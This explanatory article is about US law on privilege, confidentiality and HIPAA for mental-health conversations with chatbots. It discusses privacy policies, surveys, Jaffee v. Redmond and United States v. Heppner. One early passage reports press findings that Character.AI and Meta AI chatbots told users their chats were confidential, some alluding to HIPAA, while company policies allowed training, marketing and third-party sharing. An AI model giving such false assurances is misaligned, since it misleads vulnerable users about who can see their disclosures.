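# Legal privilege and privacy protection for mental-health conversations with chatbots

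## What is the difference between privilege, confidentiality and privacy law?

In a mental-health conversation with a chatbot, a person describes distress, symptoms or private troubles to a conversational AI product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. United States law has long protected the same kind of conversation with a licensed psychotherapist. Most of that protection depends on who the listener is. It applies to licensed professionals and to certain health organisations and their contractors, which usually excludes companies that offer chatbots to the general public.

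People often use "confidential" to refer to four separate areas of law that can protect what they tell a therapist. A privilege keeps words out of court. A duty of confidentiality obliges the person who heard them not to disclose them. Privacy law limits what an organisation does with data about people, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can search. A conversation can have any one of these protections without the others.

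### Four kinds of protection

A privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain communications out of legal proceedings, even when they are relevant. Privileges are exceptions to the general practice of American courts, which let each side in a lawsuit demand relevant information from the other side and from third parties during the stage called discovery. Courts and legislatures have therefore created few privileges. The familiar ones cover lawyers and their clients, spouses, clergy, and therapists and their patients. The Supreme Court recognised therapist-patient privilege for the federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). It protects confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist in the course of diagnosis or treatment.

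The privilege binds the court and everyone litigating in it. If a judge finds that it applies, the judge cannot order the therapist or the patient to testify about what they said in their sessions. The privilege belongs to the patient, who can invoke or waive it, and a therapist will normally raise it on the patient's behalf when a demand for disclosure arrives. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts. A patient who told a therapist about heavy drinking can still be questioned under oath about how much he drinks, and a neighbour who saw the bottles can testify about them. The privilege applies only in legal proceedings, so it would not stop a therapist from telling friends what a patient said.

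The duty of confidentiality applies to the dinner party. It requires the listener not to disclose what the speaker told them, and for therapists it comes from professional ethics codes, licensing rules and state law. A patient whose therapist breaks it can complain to the licensing board or sue. The duty has exceptions, such as a patient's suicidal or homicidal intent, which therapists explain at the start of treatment, according to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law.

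A duty of confidentiality alone also doesn't stop a court from compelling disclosure. Accountants owe their clients confidentiality, but federal courts recognise no general accountant-client privilege, so an accountant who receives a valid subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony) has to produce the client's papers. An AI company could promise its users confidentiality by contract, but it would still have to comply with a valid subpoena, as an accountant does.

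*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* recounts press investigations in which chatbots from Character.AI and Meta AI told users that their chats were confidential. Some alluded to HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. But both companies' privacy policies allowed them to use what people typed for training, new products and marketing, and to share it with third parties. By contrast, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledged in July 2025 that the law gives ChatGPT users no confidentiality.

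Privacy law regulates how organisations collect, use, share and secure personal data. The best-known American example, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), covers certain health organisations and their contractors but not most consumer chatbots. State privacy statutes and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive business practices cover some of what HIPAA leaves out. Regulators handle most enforcement. A patient can complain to the Department of Health and Human Services about a HIPAA violation but cannot sue under HIPAA itself, though some state privacy laws allow private suits.

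Privacy statutes also usually allow disclosure in response to legal process. HIPAA, for example, lets a hospital hand over a patient's records when a judge orders it. So when a company advertises its app as HIPAA-compliant, that describes how it handles data but doesn't settle whether a court could order it to produce the conversations.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. Police generally need a warrant, issued by a judge on probable cause, before they search something in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. A criminal defendant invokes the amendment by asking the judge to exclude what the police found. It does not block a subpoena from a former spouse's lawyer in a civil case or stop a company from deciding on its own to report a user to the police, because neither acts for the government. The Supreme Court has held, in cases about bank and telephone records,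 that people can lose this protection for information they hand to a third party. How far that reasoning extends to chat logs is open to argument.

### How a typed message becomes a record

A chatbot session leaves a transcript, while a therapy session leaves two people's memories and, usually, the therapist's notes. When someone sends a message to a typical consumer chatbot, the app transmits it to servers that the AI company runs or rents. A language model there generates the reply, and the company stores both sides of the exchange under the user's account.

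ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs, is the most widely used of these products, so its terms are a fair example. A Pew Research Center survey found that 44% of US adults use it (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Under its *US privacy policy* (2026, version of 10 September), OpenAI collects the user's prompts and uploaded files, the name, contact details, date of birth and payment information on the account, and the internet address, date and time of each request. This creates a verbatim, timestamped record linked to the user's name. OpenAI may train its models on the conversations unless the user opts out, and it monitors content for misuse. It may disclose information about a user's interactions to authorities or other third parties to meet a legal obligation, or if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law.

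People can read the transcripts too. OpenAI tells consumers that authorised staff and outside contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models if the user has not opted out. It also asks users, "Please do not enter sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used."

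According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a regular chat stays in the user's account, even if archived, until the user deletes it. Deleting a chat removes it from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and detached from the account, and chats it must keep longer for security or legal reasons, such as a lawful subpoena. A "temporary" chat never appears in the user's history but may stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days.

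OpenAI's privacy policy for individuals does not apply to content that the company processes for its business customers, whose contracts govern it instead. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on conversations from its healthcare workspaces. A chatbot supplied by a clinic can therefore be subject to different rules from one the patient downloaded, even if they look identical on a phone.

An AI company can revise its privacy policy largely by posting a new version, within limits set by consumer-protection law, whereas a therapist cannot change the duty of confidentiality that way. The 18 May text of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets the company update it "from time to time" by publishing the new version on the same page, unless the law requires another kind of notice. According to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026), the 30 April version was the first to state explicitly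 that OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners. The September text added the advertising history and interests of Free and Go users to the data OpenAI collects. None of these changes gives advertisers the chats themselves, and OpenAI states that it does not share them.

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced that it would train its models on users' chats unless they opted out. Until then it had done so only if they opted in. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms. Anthropic (2025) also extended the time it keeps data to five years for users who allow training. It asked existing users to make a choice and applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats. An old conversation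 about a failing marriage, for example, stayed under the old terms unless the user added to it.

### How many people confide in chatbots

In 2026 surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots for emotional purposes ranged from a tenth to a quarter, and much of the variation comes from how the question was worded. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults ever use one for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. These figures come from a February survey of 5,119 adults, the same one in which Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults use chatbots at all. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that the share falls from 20% among people aged 18 to 29 to 2% among those 65 and over.

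KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, began a poll the day after Pew's ended and found a higher share, with 16% of adults having used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. That figure includes people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments. A smaller share, 9% of all adults, had talked through personal mental-health concerns with AI as they would with a companion. The two polls therefore nearly agree on the share of adults who confide in AI, at about one in ten.

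Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* gives the largest estimate, 27% of adults who use the internet. The May 2026 survey covered social, emotional and personal use of any kind. Half of this 27% agreed that they use AI to talk through personal problems or feelings. That is 13% or 14% of internet-using adults, much closer to the other estimates. Within the same 27%, 39% occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people, and 30% had used it to explore how to deal with legal matters in their lives.

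The practice is more common among young people, and it is growing. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The 2025 figure represents about 8.2 million young people nationwide. Almost the same share (19.8%) had received counselling from a mental-health professional. Nearly two-thirds of those who had used a chatbot this way had told nobody about it.

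Many people who use chatbots for mental health do not also see a therapist. KFF found that only 42% of those who used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional, and that 30% of uninsured adults used it for this purpose, compared with 14% of insured adults. Worry about privacy is widespread but seems to be a weak deterrent. In the same poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information people give to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded some of their own.

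People do not always make a deliberate decision to confide in a chatbot. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews, diaries and focus groups to study 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with tasks such as work assignments or planning and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One could not remember how it began. Some participants expected privacy that the law does not give them. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the accounts suggest a practical difference from therapy. A therapist explains the limits of confidentiality at the first session, whereas a chatbot conversation that drifts into personal matters has no equivalent point for that explanation.

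### A parent in a custody dispute

Suppose a parent has panic attacks and has begun to drink heavily. Within a month, the parent describes both problems, in the same words, to a licensed therapist during an appointment, to a chatbot that the parent's clinic provides for patients to use between appointments, and to a general consumer chatbot. The clinic has a contract with the company that runs its chatbot. The parent uses the consumer chatbot at home, on a personal account.

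The therapist writes a few lines of notes. The clinic's chatbot and the consumer chatbot each produce a full transcript with the date and time. The clinic's chatbot keeps its transcript in a system that the clinic pays for, while the consumer chatbot keeps its transcript on the servers of an AI company that has no relationship with the clinic.

A year later the parents have separated, and each asks a family court for custody of their child. The drinking is relevant to the judge's decision. The other parent's lawyer demands the therapist's notes, the transcript from the clinic's chatbot and the conversation on the personal account. The police have not asked for any records, so the Fourth Amendment offers little protection. The parent's lawyer objects to all three demands.

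## Why does HIPAA not cover most consumer chatbots?

HIPAA applies to certain kinds of organisation, regardless of how sensitive the information is. It covers an appointment reminder from a dentist who bills insurers, but usually not an account of suicidal thoughts typed into a consumer chatbot. Whether HIPAA covers each of the three records in the custody dispute depends on who holds the record and on whose behalf.

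### The test in the regulation

The HIPAA rules directly bind three kinds of organisation, known as covered entities: health plans, health-care clearinghouses, and health-care providers that send certain transactions electronically (eCFR, *§ 160.102 Applicability*). Many of the rules also bind business associates, the companies that handle patient information for a covered entity. Whether HIPAA governs a chatbot therefore depends on whether the company that runs it is a covered entity or holds the conversations on behalf of one.

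Few AI companies are health plans or clearinghouses. A health plan provides or pays for medical care, as an insurer or Medicare does, and a clearinghouse converts billing data from one format to another. It is less clear whether an AI company is a provider. The eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions* defines a provider as anyone who "furnishes, bills, or is paid for health care in the normal course of business", and health care includes counselling about a person's mental condition. A company that sells a chatbot for anxiety could arguably meet that definition.

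A health care provider is a covered entity under HIPAA only if it transmits health information electronically in connection with a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim or a check on a patient's eligibility for coverage. These transactions are mostly between providers and health plans, so a chatbot company that charges its users' credit cards each month has no reason to send any. A psychologist who accepts only private payment and never deals electronically with an insurer is not a covered entity either, although she still owes her patients a duty of confidentiality and the privilege still covers their sessions.

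A company that is not a covered entity becomes a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on a covered entity's behalf. The definition extends to subcontractors. For example, a clinic might hire a software firm to build a chatbot for patients, and the firm might store the transcripts with a cloud company and send each message to an AI company's model. All three companies would be business associates. HIPAA requires a contract for each of these relationships, but a company that doesn't sign one is still bound by the rules because its status depends on the work it does.

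Under HIPAA, a statement about someone's mental health counts as protected health information only if a health care provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received it. A diary entry about depression does not qualify, and pasting it into a general-purpose chatbot would not normally change that.

When the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, issued the privacy rule, it acknowledged that many organisations besides the three kinds of covered entity use identifiable health information, but explained that the statute gave it no jurisdiction over them. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces this commentary. Congress extended parts of the rules to business associates in 2009, and would probably have to legislate again to bring consumer AI companies under HIPAA.

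### Applying the test to six products

When someone uses a general-purpose chatbot through a personal account, the AI company does not bill an insurer for the conversation or store it for a clinic. HIPAA therefore does not apply, even if the user describes a trauma.

A wellness app with no clinicians is usually outside HIPAA if it sells directly to the public. Companies market most AI therapy chatbots as general wellness products, according to Wessel (2025) in *AI Therapy Chatbots Raise Privacy, Safety Concerns*. That label matters to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates products that claim to diagnose or treat disease, but it doesn't determine HIPAA status. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would still be outside HIPAA if customers paid for it themselves. If a health insurer supplied the same app to its members, the developer would probably be the insurer's business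 associate under HIPAA.

Teletherapy platforms connect customers with licensed therapists by video or text. If a therapist on the platform bills insurers electronically, the therapist is a covered entity and the platform is a business associate for the records it handles on the therapist's behalf. A platform that bills insurers in its own name may itself be a covered entity. But if every customer pays by subscription and nobody involved sends a standard transaction, there may be no covered entity, even though a licensed therapist conducts the therapy.

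The parent's clinic presumably bills insurers electronically, as most clinics do. That would make the clinic a covered entity, the company that runs its chatbot a business associate, and the transcript protected health information.

Employee assistance programmes, through which employers offer workers short-term counselling, are harder to classify. An employer is not a covered entity just because it employs people. Its programme may be a group health plan, and so a covered entity, if it provides medical care and either has at least 50 participants or is run by an outside administrator. A programme that only gives employees the phone numbers of local counsellors is less likely to count as providing medical care. If an employer buys a meditation chatbot for its staff as a perk outside any health plan, HIPAA probably does not apply to what they type.

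An AI note-taker records a therapy session and drafts the therapist's note. If the therapist is a covered entity, the software's developer is a business associate and needs a contract that meets HIPAA's requirements. If a private-pay psychologist who is not a covered entity uses the same software, HIPAA applies to neither her nor the developer. A patient could not tell from the software whether HIPAA applies.

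### What happens when a patient sends records to an app

A copy of a hospital medical record can lose HIPAA protection when the patient sends it elsewhere. HIPAA gives patients the right to obtain their records, and they can direct a provider to send electronic records to an app of their choice. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), once an app not covered by HIPAA receives the information, HIPAA no longer protects it there. The hospital's own copy is still protected, but the hospital is not liable if the app later has a breach.

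The hospital generally cannot refuse the request just because it distrusts the app. If it can readily produce the records in the form the app uses, HHS says it cannot refuse on the grounds, for example, that the app will share the data for research or does not encrypt the data it stores. This guidance applies only so far as it is consistent with *Ciox Health v. Azar* (2020), in which a federal court ruled that the right to have records sent to third parties covers only electronic copies of electronic health records.

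HHS treats a chatbot app's developer as a business associate if a clinic, or someone acting on its behalf, supplies the app. The clinic may then be liable for an improper disclosure. A technical agreement that lets an app connect to a hospital's system does not by itself create that relationship, and neither does the developer's other work for hospitals. For example, a company that runs a hospital's records system and separately sells an app to the public is not liable under HIPAA for what happens to records that patients send to the app.

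A patient may also send a chatbot much more than a doctor would share. In an interview with Harvard Law Today, law professor Glenn Cohen said that a doctor who refers a patient with a breast mass to a surgeon sends the scans, pathology and relevant history, but not a psychiatric record from ten years earlier. A patient who uploads an entire chart to a chatbot sends that record too.

### ChatGPT Health and similar products

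OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It let users ask questions about their hospital records, which they connected through a health-data network called b.well, and about data from apps such as Apple Health. According to JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI*, HIPAA does not apply to the product because OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The patient, rather than the hospital, provides the records to OpenAI.

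The next day the company announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for hospitals and other health organisations. OpenAI (2026) said the product was already rolling out at institutions including Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai, and that its healthcare products support customers' HIPAA compliance. HIPAA could therefore cover a question about antidepressants asked in a hospital's version of ChatGPT but not the same question asked in the consumer version.

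In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promised that health information and memories would "never flow back" into a user's other chats, and that the company would not train its foundation models on conversations in Health. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* that the separation between health information and other chats had to be airtight, especially as OpenAI explored advertising.

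OpenAI's January promise lasted about six months. When OpenAI opened the feature to US users generally on 23 July, it allowed ChatGPT to draw on connected health information in any conversation. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access had taken place outside the dedicated space. ChatGPT asks permission by default before using the information, but users can choose to always allow it. Many users may prefer this, but the January promise was categorical, and OpenAI did not need a health regulator's approval to replace it.

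The July announcement kept OpenAI's commitment on training and added one on advertising. OpenAI does not use connected medical records, Apple Health data, or conversations that draw on them to train its foundation models or target ads, regardless of the user's training setting. Other conversations, including many about mental health, follow that setting. Someone who types about panic attacks without using connected records is covered only by OpenAI's ordinary terms.

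OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 29 June, is less absolute about training, excluding health data only "by default". It also lets a limited number of staff and service providers see the data to improve model safety, unless the user has opted out, and allows disclosure to comply with legal obligations. Under the July terms, a user who disconnects a hospital account can expect OpenAI to delete the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation.

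Other companies offer similar products. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January. Subscribers can connect lab results, health records and wearable data, and the company states that it does not train on them. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* reports that b.well also supplies Perplexity Health. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the protections in ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare as "voluntary and contractual" and warns that subpoenas and court orders could still reach the data.

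Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another advocacy group, went further, arguing to The Record that OpenAI is bound only by its own promises and can change its terms at any time. This overstates the company's freedom somewhat, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its promises, and OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some of the data may fall under health-data statutes in Washington and Nevada. Still, OpenAI set its specific commitments on training, advertising and separation itself. A hospital, by contrast, cannot start selling patients' records by posting a new privacy notice, because HIPAA requires each patient's written authorisation.

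### What "HIPAA-compliant" can mean on a product

HHS does not certify software as HIPAA-compliant, so the phrase is the seller's own description. On a product for clinics, it usually means the seller will sign a business associate contract and has built the security controls that the rules require. The clinic still has to sign the contract and use the version it covers. If a therapist pastes session notes into a personal chatbot account, the AI company's HIPAA-ready product for hospitals does not protect those notes.

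A "HIPAA compliant" label on an app that people download for themselves can mean at most that the company has chosen to follow some of the practices HIPAA requires. The label does not give users a HIPAA right to see or correct their data, and HHS cannot penalise the company under HIPAA for misusing that data. The Federal Trade Commission may step in if the label misleads people, as it did over a HIPAA seal on the website of BetterHelp, an online-therapy company.

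### What HIPAA does in a lawsuit

Even if HIPAA covered a chatbot, it would not keep the conversations out of court. Under section 164.512(e) of its regulations, a clinic may disclose the records that a judge's order expressly covers. If a lawyer sends a subpoena without such an order, the clinic may comply once it has satisfactory assurance that the lawyer has made reasonable efforts either to notify the patient or to obtain a protective order. The notice must give the patient a chance to object, and the court must resolve any objection before the clinic can rely on the notice. A protective order bars the parties from using the records outside the case and requires them to return or destroy the records when the case ends.

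These conditions give the parent in the custody dispute some time and some control over where the clinic's records go, but they do not give the judge a reason to exclude the records. In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004), the federal appeals court in Chicago interpreted the HIPAA section as a procedure for obtaining medical records in litigation and declined to find a privilege in it. The hospital kept its records out of that case because the burden of disclosure outweighed their value as evidence. A privilege has to come from another source of law, and if one applies, HIPAA's permission to disclose does not override it.

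HIPAA gives extra protection to one kind of record, psychotherapy notes. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* limits the term to a mental-health professional's notes that document or analyse what someone said in a counselling session and are kept separate from the rest of the medical record. It excludes medication details, session times, test results and any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress. A clinic generally needs the patient's written authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes, even for purposes such as insurance payment, for which it could disclose the rest of the chart without asking. The exceptions include disclosures that other law requires, so a lawyer's subpoena is not normally enough on its own, but a court order can be.

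The few lines that the parent's therapist wrote may qualify as psychotherapy notes if she keeps them in a separate file. The transcript from the clinic's chatbot probably does not, since no mental-health professional recorded it and the exchange was not a counselling session in the usual sense. If the therapist uses an AI note-taker, a draft that summarises symptoms and progress for the chart is outside the definition. A full transcript in a separate file is more likely to qualify, but the definition dates from 2000, and its drafters had in mind a therapist who writes the notes herself. A therapist who adopts such a tool may be replacing a short private note with a longer, less protected record.

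### Proposals to extend the protection

As of August 2026, no rule had added AI companies to the list of organisations that HIPAA regulates. The section containing that list was last amended in 2013. The leading proposal in Congress would not change the list, but would create a second set of rules for health information that HIPAA does not cover.

Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025, and the Senate health committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. The bill would protect information that identifies a person and relates to their health, even if no doctor, hospital or insurer ever held it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* explains that people could see the health data a company holds about them, correct it, move it to another service and have the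 company delete it within 30 days. Companies would need written permission to sell the data or use it for marketing.

That definition of health information seems broad enough to include a conversation about panic attacks, but it is less certain that the company running the chatbot would have to comply. The Senate HELP Committee's summary lists health applications, wearable-device platforms and other consumer health technology companies as examples of what the bill would regulate. A chatbot sold for anxiety fits easily. A general-purpose chatbot that some people use for emotional support might not, and much would depend on the regulations that HHS would have 18 months to write. *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee*, an advisory by the law firm Alston & Bird on Mondaq, adds that HHS would have to issue binding rules on how much health information companies may use to train and operate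 AI models.

The bill would do little about lawsuits. It would stop companies from volunteering health data to government agencies, but a warrant, subpoena or court order could still compel them to hand it over. HHS and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill, and users could not sue over violations. The committee also removed a notice requirement that might have corrected users' mistaken belief that HIPAA protects them. According to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), a comparison of the two versions written for the health-data company Sahha, the original would have required some health apps to tell users in advance that HIPAA did not protect their wellness data, and to let them opt out. This requirement would have applied without waiting for new regulations.

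In the Petrie-Flom Center's article, the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu doubts that the rules HHS would eventually write under the bill would be ambitious. HHS's last attempt to strengthen health privacy was a 2024 rule on reproductive-health records, which a federal judge in Texas struck down after about a year. Liu expects an agency that anticipates lawsuits to write narrow rules and borrow from HIPAA. He concedes that the bill would give HHS much clearer authority than it had in 2024.

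The bill still needs approval from the full Senate and the House. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* gives the July committee vote as its most recent progress. The article also describes a newer discussion draft from Cassidy, the PATIENT AI Act, which mainly concerns how federal agencies review and pay for medical AI. California has already enacted a law that, from January 2027, will treat businesses that offer health-care chatbots as providers under the state's medical-confidentiality statute. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) notes that the designation applies only for the purposes of that statute, so it does not make the businesses covered entities under HIPAA.

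Others want a federal law specifically for chatbots. In *AI's privacy tipping point* (2026), an opinion piece for The Hill, the lawyer Bryan Rotella called for a "HIPAA for chatbots" that would make prompts private by default and require companies to get informed consent in plain language and disclose breaches. He was responding to a ruling that attorney-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's conversations with a chatbot. A law modelled on HIPAA could limit what AI companies do with such conversations, but it would not have changed that ruling unless it also created a privilege.

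## Does therapist-patient privilege apply to a chatbot?

Therapist-patient privilege almost certainly does not apply to a consumer chatbot, because it covers conversations with licensed professionals and a chatbot has no licence. No court appears to have ruled on the question yet. The best guides are the Supreme Court decision that established the privilege in federal courts and several 2026 rulings about people who used chatbots for legal work.

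### Jaffee v. Redmond

In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in an Illinois village, answered a call about a fight and shot and killed Ricky Allen. She testified that he was about to stab someone, but his relatives testified that he was unarmed. Allen's estate sued Redmond, and its lawyers learned during discovery that she had attended about 50 counselling sessions after the shooting with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker. They demanded Beyer's notes to help them cross-examine Redmond. When Redmond and Beyer defied the trial judge's order to disclose the notes, he told the jury it could presume that the contents were unfavourable to Redmond. The jury awarded the estate $545,000.

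An appeals court ordered a new trial, and in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, by seven votes to two, that the therapy notes were privileged. The Court relied on Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets federal courts recognise privileges by interpreting common-law principles "in the light of reason and experience". Under the Court's earlier cases, a new privilege must serve interests important enough to outweigh the need for evidence.

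Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness by examining the patient and running tests, whereas a psychotherapist depends on what the patient is willing to say. The mere possibility of disclosure might make patients hold back. He also thought courts would lose little evidence, because without a privilege patients would not make many of the damaging statements that litigants want. As for experience, all 50 states and the District of Columbia had already enacted some form of the privilege.

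Beyer was a social worker rather than a psychiatrist or psychologist, so the Court also had to decide whether the privilege covered social workers. It extended the privilege to licensed social workers because they provided much of the country's mental-health treatment, often to people who could not afford a psychiatrist. A committee of judges and lawyers had left social workers out of a proposed federal privilege in 1972, but the number of states regulating the profession rose from 12 then to all 50 by 1996.

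The U.S. Supreme Court refused to let judges override the privilege when the need for the evidence outweighed the patient's privacy, as the appeals court would have allowed. It reasoned that patients and therapists need to know in advance whether the law will protect what they say. The Court left most other details to later cases, although a footnote suggested that the privilege must give way when only a therapist's disclosure can prevent serious harm.

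Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the majority had considered the benefits of the privilege but ignored that it would leave some people unable to prove a valid claim or defence. He wrote that for most of history people had worked out their troubles with parents, friends and bartenders, yet there was no mother-child privilege. He also doubted that fear of litigation deterred many patients, since psychotherapy was already thriving before the privilege existed.

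Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined only the part of the dissent about social workers. In that part, Scalia pointed out that states disagreed widely about which of a social worker's conversations to protect. By his count, ten states effectively gave social workers no privilege. He thought Congress should decide the matter.

A chatbot user could cite the majority's point about cost, since uninsured adults are especially likely to turn to AI for mental health support. But the majority extended the privilege from some licensed professions to another, which every state already regulated. Scalia doubted that the lack of a privilege would deter people from seeking therapy, and that argument seems stronger for chatbots than for therapists. Millions of people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, though some may wrongly believe they have one.

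### Which privilege law applies

*Jaffee* does not bind the family court that will decide the custody dispute, because state courts apply their own privilege law. The parent's lawyer will therefore start with the state's privilege statute. Federal courts also apply state privilege law in civil cases when state law governs the claim.

Those statutes differ in whom they cover. In 1996 a few covered only psychiatrists and psychologists, while Utah's rule extended to marriage therapists, counsellors and specialist psychiatric nurses. Texas included people involved in treating or examining drug abusers. Aronson's *The Mental Health Provider Privilege in the Wake of Jaffe v. Redmond* reports that the drafters of the Uniform Rules of Evidence, a model code that states can adopt, later broadened their privilege to cover mental health providers generally. The federal privilege has also developed case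 by case. The treatise chapter *§ 40.03 Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege* explains that lower courts have had to settle the questions the Supreme Court left open.

### Testing a consumer chatbot

Under *Jaffee*, the privilege applies only to confidential communications between a patient and a licensed psychotherapist in the course of diagnosis or treatment.

A consumer chatbot fails the licence requirement, though courts have occasionally relaxed it. In *Oleszko v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2001), the federal appeals court for the western states extended the privilege to unlicensed counsellors in an employee assistance programme, partly because such programmes help employees get treatment. But those counsellors were people, and their programme had links to licensed therapists. To extend *Oleszko* to ChatGPT, a lawyer would have to persuade a court to drop the requirement for a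 human professional altogether.

Whether a chatbot provides diagnosis or treatment is more debatable. Companies that sell emotional-support apps tend not to claim that their apps do either. The company behind one such app, Ash, advertises it as the first AI designed for therapy but does not quite call it an AI therapist (ClearHealthCosts, 2026). If an Ash user claimed the privilege, the other side's lawyer would cite that careful wording as evidence that no treatment took place.

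The user would answer that the app works like treatment. In a trial of Therabot, an experimental chatbot, participants' depressive symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. According to *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, participants also reported a bond with the chatbot similar to the one patients form with a human therapist. This is fairly good evidence that a purpose-built chatbot can provide something a court might call treatment, but much weaker evidence that a general chatbot does so when someone using it to plan a work trip begins describing a panic attack.

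Arguing that a chatbot provides treatment can also draw attention to its lack of a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on mental health treatment. If that claim succeeded, it would help show that a chatbot can treat someone, but only by establishing that it did so without a licence. Faegre Drinker's *The Risks of Using GenAI for Mental Health Services* reports that Illinois goes further and reserves clinical decisions in mental health for licensed professionals.

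Confidentiality depends partly on the AI company's terms, and OpenAI's terms let people inside and outside the company see some conversations. But therapists also use outside companies to store notes and carry video calls, so a company's involvement does not by itself defeat confidentiality. Under California's Evidence Code, a privileged communication does not lose its protection just because it is electronic or because the people who deliver or store it can read it. That rule helps a patient who emails a therapist, but it does not create a privilege for someone who has no therapist.

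It is also unclear whether a chatbot user is communicating with anyone. If the chatbot is only software, typing into it is more like keeping a diary, and diaries are not privileged.

### United States v. Heppner

The most prominent ruling on chatbots and privilege so far concerned attorney-client rather than therapist-patient privilege. In October 2025 a federal grand jury indicted Bradley Heppner, a company executive, on charges that included defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him in November, they searched his home and seized documents and devices, including about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

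After learning that he was the target of the investigation, Heppner had used Claude to write reports on his possible defences. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. He entered information from them, among other things, and later shared the reports with them. When prosecutors wanted to read the documents, his lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, the more limited protection for material prepared for litigation.

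In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the prosecutors on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. He believed it was the first decision in the country on whether either protection covers a person's exchanges with a public AI platform about a pending criminal investigation.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two of these elements and possibly all three. He thought the claim failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had compared a chatbot to a word processor, whose user is not talking to anyone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that every recognised privilege requires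 "a trusting human relationship". The phrase comes from *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay by Robbins, a law professor who opposes a new privilege for AI. For lawyers, that relationship is with a licensed professional who owes the client fiduciary duties and can face discipline.

Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy he cited, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.

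Rakoff considered the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But since they had not directed him to do so, Rakoff asked whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but an unprivileged document does not become privileged when a client hands it to a lawyer.

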